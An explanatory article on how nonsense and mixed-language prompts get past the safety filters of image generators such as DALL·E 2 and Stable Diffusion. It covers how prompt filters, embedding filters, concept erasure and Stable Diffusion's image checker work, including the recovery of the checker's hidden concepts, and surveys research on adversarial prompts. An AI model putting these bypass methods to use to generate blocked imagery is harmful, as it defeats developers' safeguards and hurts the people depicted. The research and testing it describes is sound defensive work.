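# Nonsense and mixed-language prompts that bypass the safety filters of image generators

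## How does an image generator turn words into pictures, and where are its safeguards?

A text-to-image generator is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Two well-known examples from 2022 are OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and both have many successors. Most generators come with safeguards against pictures that their developers prohibit. An adversarial prompt is designed to get past a safeguard and still make the generator draw what the safeguard should block. Some adversarial prompts use ordinary words, while others look like gibberish or scraps of several languages run together but still make the generator draw a specific thing.

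The safeguards are meant to block content such as sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material and, on many services, violent or hateful scenes. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated material of the first two kinds since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not market systems that generate such material unless they build in "adequate technical safeguards", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

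### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. When a user enters a harmless prompt such as "a cat and a bird", a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, a text encoder turns the pieces into numbers, and a denoiser uses the numbers to turn random noise into a picture.

The pieces are called tokens, and the usual way to find them is byte pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this method from data compression to help translation programs handle rare words. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare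 words stay in pieces. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the program first joined "r" to the end mark, then "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the word-final "r". It could then split "lower", which was not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er".

A made-up word goes through the same procedure and is also split into known pieces. No step checks whether the word means anything. The 2015 version could still fail on a character missing from its training text. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes a later variant that starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and can encode any input with a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces.

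Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case and has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. "Cat" and "bird" are common enough to have their own tokens. The encoder accepts at most 76 tokens at a time, between a start marker and an end marker.

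CLIP's other half is an image encoder, and the two halves have a common training task. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying text from the internet. In each round of training they took a batch of $N$ pairs, and both encoders turned their inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers of equal length. The training then pushed up the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and pushed down the similarity of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The measure was cosine similarity:

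$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, the embedding of "a cat" is closer to the embeddings of cat photographs than to those of bridges. Several safeguards rely on this shared space for text and pictures. But the model is trained only to match text with pictures, and it still produces embeddings for strings that never occur as captions, even though the training sets no rule for them.

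CLIP summarizes a whole text in a single embedding, which it takes from the position of the end marker. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design on which Stable Diffusion is based. In this design, the text encoder gives the denoiser a row of numbers for each token instead of one embedding for the whole text. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP encoder that is already trained and leaves it unchanged.

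Rombach and colleagues also reduced computation by generating pictures in a compressed form. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and restore them, shrinks each side of the picture by a factor $f$. With $f = 8$, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid called the latent. The denoiser works only on latents. It starts from a grid of random noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps. A decoder then expands the finished latent into a full picture in a single pass.

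The words enter at every one of these steps, through cross-attention. For each position in the latent, the denoiser computes a query, $Q$. For each token of the prompt it computes a key, $K$, and a value, $V$. The operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax turns the match between a query and all the keys into weights that add up to 1, so each position receives a blend of the token values in which the best-matching tokens count most. The effect is visible in a figure in *A-STAR* (2023) that maps the weights for a picture of a cat and a bird: the weight of "cat" is high where the cat appears, and the weight of "bird" where the bird does.

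### The training loss

The denoiser gets its ability from one simple exercise, and the formula for it returns in several of the attacks. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took clean pictures, added a known amount of noise, and trained a network to recover the noise. The recipe for a noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

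Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution, and $t$ is the step number, from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is nearly intact and $x_{1000}$ is practically pure noise.

With a prompt and a latent added, the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, takes the form that Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, use:

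$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\, t,\, \epsilon}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c) \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

- $x$ is a training picture and $c$ the text that goes with it. When someone uses the finished generator, $c$ is the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also call it a "concept".
- $z_t$ is the latent of the picture after the addition of noise for step $t$.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise that the training program really added.
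- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c)$ is the denoiser's prediction of that noise, given the noisy latent and the text. The letter $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2^2$ is the squared error: subtract prediction from truth at every position, square the differences, add them up.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, steps and draws of noise.

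If the true noise at one position is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.5, that position adds 0.09 to the loss. A caption that fits the picture helps the model predict the noise, so the error tends to be smaller than with a wrong caption.

The noisy picture is a known mixture of the clean picture and noise, so an estimate of either one is enough to calculate the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean picture as equivalent formulations. Ho and colleagues chose to predict noise partly because predicting the clean picture gave them worse samples in early experiments. They also chose the plain squared error for practical reasons. The full derivation weights each step differently, and dropping those weights improved their score on a standard set of small pictures from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better).

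Generators usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt through a technique with the name classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes a prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c)$, and another without it, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and the program multiplies it by a factor $s$ before adding it back:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

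Suppose the prediction at one position is 5 without the prompt and 7 with it. With $s = 3$, the program uses $5 + 3 \times (7 - 5) = 11$, and the picture follows the words more closely than if the program had used 7. An important group of safeguards is based on the same subtraction with the sign reversed.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can place safeguards before, during or after image generation. A prompt filter checks the text before generation. The simplest kind is a word list, where the service refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. A text classifier is a separate network, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, that scores the whole prompt. It can therefore catch an unacceptable sentence made of individually harmless words, which a word list cannot. Some current services also have a language model rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator.

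An embedding-based filter works later in the process, on the numbers that a text encoder produces. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that blocks any text whose embedding falls within a set distance of a forbidden word's embedding. Such a filter can stop a synonym that no blocklist includes. Comparing a prompt with one concept at a time proved too coarse, so *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes comparing it with whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts. It also adds a small network that rearranges CLIP's text embeddings for safety purposes.

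Anyone who runs an open model such as Stable Diffusion on their own computer can bypass its safety filter without a clever prompt, by deleting the lines of code that call the filter. Concept removal, which researchers also call erasure or unlearning, addresses this by changing the model, or the way it generates images, so that it no longer draws the unwanted content.

The most thorough approach would be to train a new model on pictures from which the unwanted material is missing. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes a great deal of computing, and that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers did filter the training data, can still produce some harmful content. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, is cheaper. The main example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets it out, ESD needs no training pictures, only the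 words for the concept $c$. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, on this loss:

$$L_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c) - \left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t \mid c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]\right) \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

The term in square brackets is what the word for the concept contributes in the original model. ESD subtracts this contribution, scaled by a strength $\eta$, whereas ordinary guidance adds it. In the example with 5 and 7, setting $\eta = 1$ makes the target $5 - 2 = 3$. The second copy learns to move away from the concept when given the word. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words enter, and suits targets that depend on particular words, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other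 layers and is meant for removing a concept globally, such as nudity.

The loss represents the concept only through $c$, the chosen words. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this as a key limitation of ESD, which targets the specific concept but does not account for others close to it in meaning or for unrelated ones that should be preserved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) covers many methods related to ESD. Most alter the denoiser, but a few alter the text encoder instead, which requires a large and carefully chosen dataset.

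Concept removal can also work without changing the model's weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD, 2022) changes the guidance during image generation, pushing the prediction at each step away from a description of inappropriate content. SLD came with I2P, a collection of prompts for testing how often a generator produces such content. As with filters, a person with a copy of the model can switch off the extra guidance.

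Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards a picture. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes two safeguards adapted to these generators. One is a version of the ESD loss that uses velocities instead of noise. The other, DVE, needs no training and works on directions in the velocity field.

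An image checker comes last, between the finished picture and the user. The best-documented one belongs to Stable Diffusion, although its developers published the code without an explanation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code of version 1.4 what it does. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $v$. The program compares $v$ with 17 stored embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_{17}$, each of which stands for an unsafe concept and has its own threshold $\tau_i$. If

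$$\cos(v, u_i) > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i,$$

the user gets a black image. The stored embeddings come from words, which CLIP's text encoder turned into numbers, and the comparison works because CLIP's training brought words and matching pictures together. Three further embeddings mark "special care" concepts. A picture that comes close to any of them causes the program to lower the 17 thresholds, so that it blocks more readily.

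The developers released only the numbers, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches, much like guessing a weak password. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content, and the three special care concepts referred to children. None concerned violence, so the checker let violent pictures through even when no one tried to evade it.

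The checker also blocked pictures it should have allowed. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The checker relies on distances in CLIP's space, and CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts.

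### What makes a prompt adversarial

Getting past a filter is easy if the picture does not matter: a prompt about butterflies will do it. Yang and colleagues therefore define an adversarial prompt by two conditions, and always in relation to some other prompt that the safeguard blocks. Write $p_t$ for the blocked prompt, $p_a$ for the candidate, $M(p)$ for the picture that the generator makes from $p$, and $F$ for the filter, which gives 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". Given $F(M, p_t) = 1$, the prompt $p_a$ is adversarial if

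1. $F(M, p_a) = 0$, so the filter passes it, and
2. $M(p_a)$ resembles what $p_t$ would have produced.

In one demonstration, researchers put an extra filter around DALL·E 2 to block cats and dogs, then searched for replacements for the forbidden words. One result was the made-up word "mowwly". The filter allowed the sentence containing it, and DALL·E 2 drew a cat.

The definition applies to concept removal with a small change. The safeguard is the weakened model itself, and there is no decision to block or pass, so Zhang and colleagues check only whether an altered prompt makes the model draw the erased concept again.

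Both conditions can hold because the filter and the generator process the same text with different models. A word list compares spellings, so it doesn't block "Mowwly", which is not on it. The generator's text encoder splits the same string into tokens and computes numbers from them. If those numbers are close enough to the ones for "cat", the denoiser draws a cat. A text classifier has its own vocabulary and its own training examples, mostly in ordinary language, so its score for an invented word may have little to do with what the generator draws.

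An embedding-based filter processes a prompt more like the generator does, especially if both use the same text encoder. Their results can still differ, because the filter typically compares one summary embedding with a threshold, while the denoiser in Stable Diffusion uses the embedding of every token at every step.

Yang and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat every possible prompt as a point in the space of text embeddings, where the prompts that would produce a cat form a ball. Any filter, even one that examines the finished picture, amounts to a boundary between blocked and passed points. If the boundary cuts through the ball, the prompts in the part that passes are adversarial. This is an intuition, not a proof, because a filter whose boundary enclosed the whole ball would leave no adversarial prompts. A developer could enclose the ball by drawing the boundary very wide,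 but the filter would then refuse many harmless prompts.

### Access and measures

The difficulty of finding an adversarial prompt depends on what the searcher can see. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change in the prompt's numerical representation would change the result. Zhang and colleagues assume this access, which is realistic for open models and for developers testing their own. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit prompts and receive a picture or a refusal, usually for a fee per attempt. Yang and colleagues assume this access for DALL·E 2, but the searcher also has a public text encoder on their own computer. For Stable Diffusion, that encoder can be identical to the one inside the generator. DALL·E 2's encoder is secret, so a different public CLIP model has to stand in, and the method then relies on transfer,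 meaning that a prompt found on one model also works on another.

Researchers report results with two measures, which follow the two conditions of the definition. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that a filter lets through, whatever the picture shows. The attack success rate, ASR-N, is the share of prompts that give at least one prohibited picture in $N$ attempts. If a filter passes 80 of 100 prompts and 30 of those 80 yield a prohibited picture within four attempts, the bypass rate is 80% and the ASR-4 is 30%. A high bypass rate alone may mean only that the prompts have lost their intended meaning.

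Each attempt starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives different pictures. In the swimsuit test, about half passed and half did not. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of at least one success. If every prompt in a set had a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, the expected success rate over $N$ attempts would be $1 - 0.8^N$, or 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 89% for ten. An ASR-1 from one experiment is therefore not comparable with an ASR-10 from another, even if both describe the same safeguard. Both figures also depend on how pictures are judged to be prohibited. In large experiments, this is usually done by another classifier, which also makes errors.

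## How can a nonsense string mean something to an image generator?

In late May 2022 Giannis Daras, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, claimed on Twitter that the meaningless words "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL·E 2 draw birds. The words came from DALL·E 2 itself, which often drew letters that formed no recognisable word when a prompt called for writing in the picture. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that some of these strings produced consistent pictures when used as prompts, and suggested that the generator had developed a hidden vocabulary.

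Daras and Dimakis's method requires only the ability to submit prompts. They chose a word, such as "vegetables", and asked for a picture likely to contain it in writing, for example "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They then copied the letters from the picture and submitted them as a new prompt. One string from the farmers' picture, "Vicootes", produced images of vegetables, and another, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced images of birds. The original prompt had not mentioned birds, so Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfere with their crops. This explanation is weak evidence because they came up with it after seeing the result, and a similar story would fit almost anything found on a farm. A picture of two whales talking about food contained the text "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced images of seafood.

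The bird string also worked inside longer prompts. Adding "cartoon" gave cartoon birds, though some other styles gave flying insects. A second string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", gave bugs or other pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. Many attempts failed. Some drawn strings gave unrelated pictures, and finding reliable ones took a lot of experimentation. Daras and Dimakis do not report how many strings they tried, so the method's success rate is unknown.

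### The dispute over a hidden vocabulary

Other researchers objected within days. "No, DALL-E doesn't have a secret language," the research analyst Benjamin Hilton wrote, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. When Hilton added "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs, he got sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. His best guess was "random chance", or possibly that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like a species' two-part Latin name.

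In a Twitter thread on 31 May, Bach (2022) accepted the bird result but rejected the explanation. In his view, the letters in the pictures are failed attempts at spelling and come out differently each time, so they are not words of any language. But a random string can still map to a consistent region of the embedding space, so the generator repeatedly draws the same kind of thing.

In their paper, Daras and Dimakis thanked commenters on Twitter and conceded that their method was unreliable. They argued that even a few working strings would be a serious problem, because they might get past text filters and because unpredictable behaviour is a concern even when it is rare. When they presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2022, the abstract still said that DALL·E 2 "seems to have a hidden vocabulary".

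Their reply does not answer Bach's objection. To show that the drawn letters belong to a vocabulary, they would have to show that these letters produce consistent pictures more often than random strings of similar length and appearance. The paper does not make this comparison. Another problem, pointed out in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*, is that few people had access to DALL·E 2 at the time, and the pictures they shared were a hand-picked sample of its output.

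### Shared tokens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) proposed an explanation that doesn't require a secret language. CLIP's tokenizer splits the Latin bird family names Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers) into tokens, and the made-up word "Apoploe" shares the initial tokens of both. If CLIP learned to associate those tokens with birds from captions that contained the Latin names, it could also associate "Apoploe" with birds.

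Millière presented this as a possible and perhaps partial explanation. It accounts for the first word of the string but not for "vesrreaitais". One way to test it would be to keep the shared tokens, vary everything else and count how often birds appear. In a related observation, The Conversation reported that removing single characters from gibberish words seemed to corrupt the pictures in very specific ways. The article described both the Latin resemblance and the tokenizer as incomplete explanations.

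Deliberately constructed words give better evidence that pieces of words carry associations. Millière joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for a thing into macaronic words, and DALL·E 2 often drew that thing.

### Words that only look right

Some invented words contain no meaningful piece of a real word and still give predictable pictures. Millière calls their use evocative prompting. It relies on a word's general resemblance to a class of real words, for example in its ending or letter combinations. Pseudo-Latin in the form of a species name gives pictures of organisms. Among invented place names, "Woldenbüchel" gave scenes like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" gave an old Italian town. "Beaussoncour" gave a historic French town in DALL·E 2. In DALL·E mini, a smaller and unrelated model, it gave pictures reminiscent of 17th-century French portraits,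 so only the association with France carried over.

A user can make the pictures more specific by including English words, or parts of them, in the nonsense string. "Flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects, "watosus swimensis" gave aquatic animals, and "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals. Millière's evidence for all of this is sample pictures, without counts or a comparison group. Two later studies measured related effects in Stable Diffusion.

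Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, started from a well-known psychological experiment. Shown a spiky shape and a round one, most people give the name "kiki" to the spiky shape and "bouba" to the round one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor built 648 three-syllable words, half from letters with "sharp" sounds, such as "kitaki", and half from letters with "round" sounds, such as "bodubo". Stable Diffusion drew objects for each word, and CLIP's image encoder turned the pictures into an average embedding $\hat v$, scaled to length 1. Each word then received the score

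$$\gamma = \hat v \cdot \hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction in CLIP's space that leads from ten adjectives such as "round" and "plump" to ten such as "spiky" and "jagged". A higher score means a more angular object. For a randomly chosen pair of one sharp-sounding and one round-sounding word, the sharp-sounding word had the higher score about 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 77% when they skipped the pictures and used CLIP's text embeddings directly, so the association is already present in the text encoder.

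People could see the difference too, but not always easily. Participants who had to match two pictures to "kiki" and "bouba" were right 73% of the time, but only 55% of the time with other pairs of words from the set. The spelling of a nonsense word thus affects the picture, but the effect Alper and Averbuch-Elor measured is on an object's shape and doesn't determine which object appears.

Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested whether some nonsense words give more consistent pictures than others. He built 200 words from sound clusters that have loose associations in English, such as "sn-" (snout, sniff) and "-oid" (humanoid). For comparison, he used 100 pronounceable random words, 50 strings of consonants and four words with known visual associations, such as "mushroom". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures for each,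 5,664 in all. A word's purity is the share of its 16 pictures whose closest match among the other 5,663 is a picture of the same word. If matches were random, purity would average $15/5663$, or about 0.3%.

| Kind of string | Mean purity | Median purity |
|---|---|---|
| Known words | 67% | 69% |
| Built from English sound clusters | 37% | 31% |
| Random but pronounceable | 21% | 6% |
| Consonants only | 14% | 0% |

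The words built from sound clusters did clearly better than the random words. The difference between pronounceable words and consonant strings was not statistically significant, so being pronounceable may not help by itself. The results were also uneven. For at least half of the consonant strings, none of the 16 pictures had its closest match within the same set, but a few strings did well enough to raise the average to 14%.

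Seven of the 200 constructed words reached a purity of 100%, and Fraser traced four of them to real words. "Skogum" gave forests, and "skog" is Swedish for forest. "Groomus" gave weddings. Fraser concludes that the other three, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", are consistent because of sound patterns alone. But he had excluded "crashor" because it contains the English word "crash". "Crashax" contains "crash" too, and "broomix" contains "broom", so by his own standard only "snudgeoid", which gave humanoid robots, supports that conclusion. Two of the random words also reached 100%, and one, "coxen", is part of the name of an Australian bird, Coxen's fig parrot. Fraser's most consistent words therefore fit Millière's token explanation at least as well as an explanation based on sound.

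### Far more strings than sentences

These explanations concern strings that resemble something. More generally, we can expect some nonsense to produce definite pictures because a text encoder accepts any sequence of tokens, and hardly any of these sequences are language.

With CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a prompt with 16 positions, about the length of a sentence, can take

$$49{,}000^{16} \approx 10^{75}$$

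different forms. Some of these sequences are impossible to type, because the tokenizer would join "c" and "at" into "cat", but the number remains enormous. Suppose, generously, that a writer of sensible text could choose among 1,000 tokens at every position. That would make $1{,}000^{16} = 10^{48}$ sensible prompts, or one in $10^{27}$ of the total. Everything else is nonsense, and the encoder still places each string somewhere in the same space as "a photo of a bird".

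Many nonsense strings may therefore lie close to any ordinary phrase, even if a random string has almost no chance of doing so. For illustration, if only one sequence in $10^{60}$ were close enough to a phrase about a bird to produce an image of one, there would still be $10^{15}$ such sequences. This doesn't prove that such strings exist, because an encoder could in principle send all nonsense to a region of its own.

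Evidence that gibberish can mean something to an image generator comes from computer searches. The method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) starts with a picture and looks for tokens that match it according to CLIP. The resulting prompts mixed real words with gibberish and sometimes emojis, and Stable Diffusion generated new pictures from them with the main features of the original. Daras and Dimakis had already conjectured that CLIP's embedding of their own string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", is close to that of "bird", but they did not measure the distance.

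How close does an embedding have to be? Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, provide a partial answer for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took 1,000 random pairs of common nouns, such as "armour" and "spider", and mixed the embeddings of two prompts:

$$e = r\,e_A + (1 - r)\,e_B$$

With $r = 1$ the mixture is the embedding for the first noun, and with $r = 0.5$ it is the midpoint. They generated ten pictures from each mixture and used CLIP to check which of the two things appeared in at least two of the ten. When $r$ was 0.7 or more, the thing named by the first noun appeared for every pair. At the midpoint, 62% of pairs produced pictures showing both things together, such as an armoured spider.

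An embedding can therefore be well away from that of any ordinary noun and still produce a recognisable picture. The ball of embeddings that produce a spider is fairly large, at least in the directions towards other nouns. Matsuhira and colleagues did not test other directions, and the embedding of a nonsense string might deviate in any of them.

Together these results support Bach's account. The encoder gives a string the same embedding every time, and the denoiser always draws something, because it has no mechanism for flagging a prompt that makes no sense. If the embedding falls within the range that produces birds, most of the pictures will show birds, whatever noise they start from. Researchers have measured such ranges for real words and mixtures of them, but not for the original bird string, so the account remains an inference in that case.

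### Text embeddings and pictures group prompts differently

Distance in the text space is also an imperfect guide to what a picture will show. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, found this while developing MMP-Attack, a method that adds a few tokens to a prompt to replace one object in the picture with another. They had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates, such as one about something sitting on a park bench, and inserted each of the words "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into every template to make 400 prompts. They plotted the prompts twice, once by their text embeddings and once by the CLIP image embeddings of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them.

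In the first plot the four subjects were mixed together, and a sentence about a cat on a bench could be closer to the same sentence about a dog than to another sentence about a cat. In the second plot the prompts clustered by subject. According to Yang, Bai and colleagues, the plots differ because a text embedding reflects all the words of a prompt, including the template, while an image embedding mainly reflects the main object.

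If this pattern extends to nonsense, a string that produces pictures of birds could be far from the phrase "a bird" overall in the text space and match it only in the features that determine the picture's subject. But all 400 prompts were ordinary English sentences, so applying the pattern to nonsense is an inference. The plot also uses only the summary embedding of each prompt, and the subject may be much clearer in the separate token embeddings that guide the denoiser.

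### What the parts of a garbled prompt do

Researchers have studied the workings of garbled prompts most closely in language models, which continue a text instead of producing an image. Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a program to search for ten-token prompts that would make the language model Pythia produce a particular continuation. It found 208, nearly all unreadable. When the researchers removed tokens one at a time, they found that 73% of the prompts had at least one superfluous token, probably because the search had to fill all ten positions.

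Next they tried 10,000 replacements for each remaining token. Some tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace but which could not be removed. Others were keywords loosely connected to the output, and only related words could replace them, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace. That finding probably doesn't carry over to image generators, because a language model continues directly from the last token and a denoiser does not.

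An earlier experiment seems to contradict the idea that a few keywords account for most of a garbled prompt's effect. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word and found that this generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones. The results may differ because of the replacements used, since a token can have several substitutes that barely change the output even if the unknown-word marker isn't one of them. Both results are consistent with garbled prompts being fragile but partly explicable.

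MMP-Attack gives some evidence that image generators have keywords. Its added tokens often included words related to the new object, even though Yang, Bai and colleagues had removed the 20 closest synonyms from the vocabulary.

A garbled prompt and an ordinary one can have the same effect while producing different activity inside the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a small part of a language model's internal activity. The classifiers were highly accurate, although the paired prompts led to similar outputs. The garbled prompts also relied more on tokens that were rare in the training data. The classifier result counts against the simplest version of the general explanation, in which a nonsense string works by reproducing the internal state of an ordinary phrase.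 If image generators behave in the same way, a nonsense string only needs to match the aspects of that state that affect the output.

Other work suggests that such strings do not depend entirely on one model's quirks. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for unreadable versions of sentences that several language models can translate back into normal text. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) examines BabelTele, a way of rewriting text that gives up human readability but aims to keep the meaning usable for language models. BabelTele texts were much harder for several models to predict than the originals or ordinary summaries.

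Results on language models are becoming more relevant to image generators, because newer generators use language models as text encoders. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, examined what three of these generators, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, take from the encoder. They replaced each token's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences, which removed all information about the rest of the prompt. For most combinations of model and test set, an AI judge rated the resulting pictures at least as good as normal ones in more than 40% of cases. The figure rose to about 65% when the averages also reflected which word a token belonged to and where it stood in the prompt.

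In these newer generators, much of the picture depends on single words and their order, and a word's meaning depends partly on how its tokens combine. For example, "housework" and "workhouse" consist of the same two tokens. Older designs need more context. In the same test with word and position information, the figure was only 4% for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In these older models, each token of a nonsense string therefore probably doesn't just add a fixed meaning. Spingarn and colleagues did not test nonsense words, and they left misspellings and rare words out of one of their test sets because the newer generators often failed on them even with normal embeddings.

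## Why do mixed fragments of foreign words work?

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' description of the first version of Stable Diffusion, lists English as the only language. Yet the generator also draws some things correctly when a user names them in Spanish or German. It learned from captions from the web, and because some of these were in other languages, it also learned to associate pieces of foreign words with pictures. This makes macaronic prompting possible, in which a person joins pieces of several foreign words for the same thing into a word that exists in no language and still gets a picture of the thing.

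### Foreign captions in the training data

Stable Diffusion's training captions come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pictures with accompanying text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) gathered the pictures from public web pages along with their alt text, the short description that a page's author can attach to a picture. They then ran a language-detection program on the text.

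| Language detected | Pictures with text |
|---|---|
| English | 2.32 billion |
| One of more than 100 other languages | 2.26 billion |
| None with confidence (often names of products or places) | 1.27 billion |

French accounts for 7.4% of the foreign-language pairs, or about 167 million captions. German and Spanish each account for 6.6%, or about 149 million.

CompVis trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on the English image-caption pairs for 237,000 steps, then on 170 million high-resolution pictures for another 194,000. LAION, which published the data, lists the high-resolution set as a subset of the multilingual collection, chosen by picture size. Foreign captions were therefore probably common in the second round, although neither organisation gives their share. Elsewhere in the model card, CompVis describes all the training data as English, which conflicts with LAION's listing.

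Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, measured how well generators know foreign nouns. They translated 193 English nouns for visible things, such as "bird" and "snow", into six languages. For each noun in each language they generated ten pictures, and used CLIP's image encoder to compare them with the ten pictures for the English noun. The score is the average similarity over all the pairs:

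$$X_c = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of a picture made from the foreign word, $v_j$ is the embedding of one made from the English word, and $n = 10$. The table shows some of the averages, multiplied by 100.

| Generator | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 69 | 52 | 46 | 39 | 32 | 28 |
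| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 24 |
| DALL-E mini | 78 | 59 | 50 | 49 | 33 | 34 |
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 29 | 28 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 36 |

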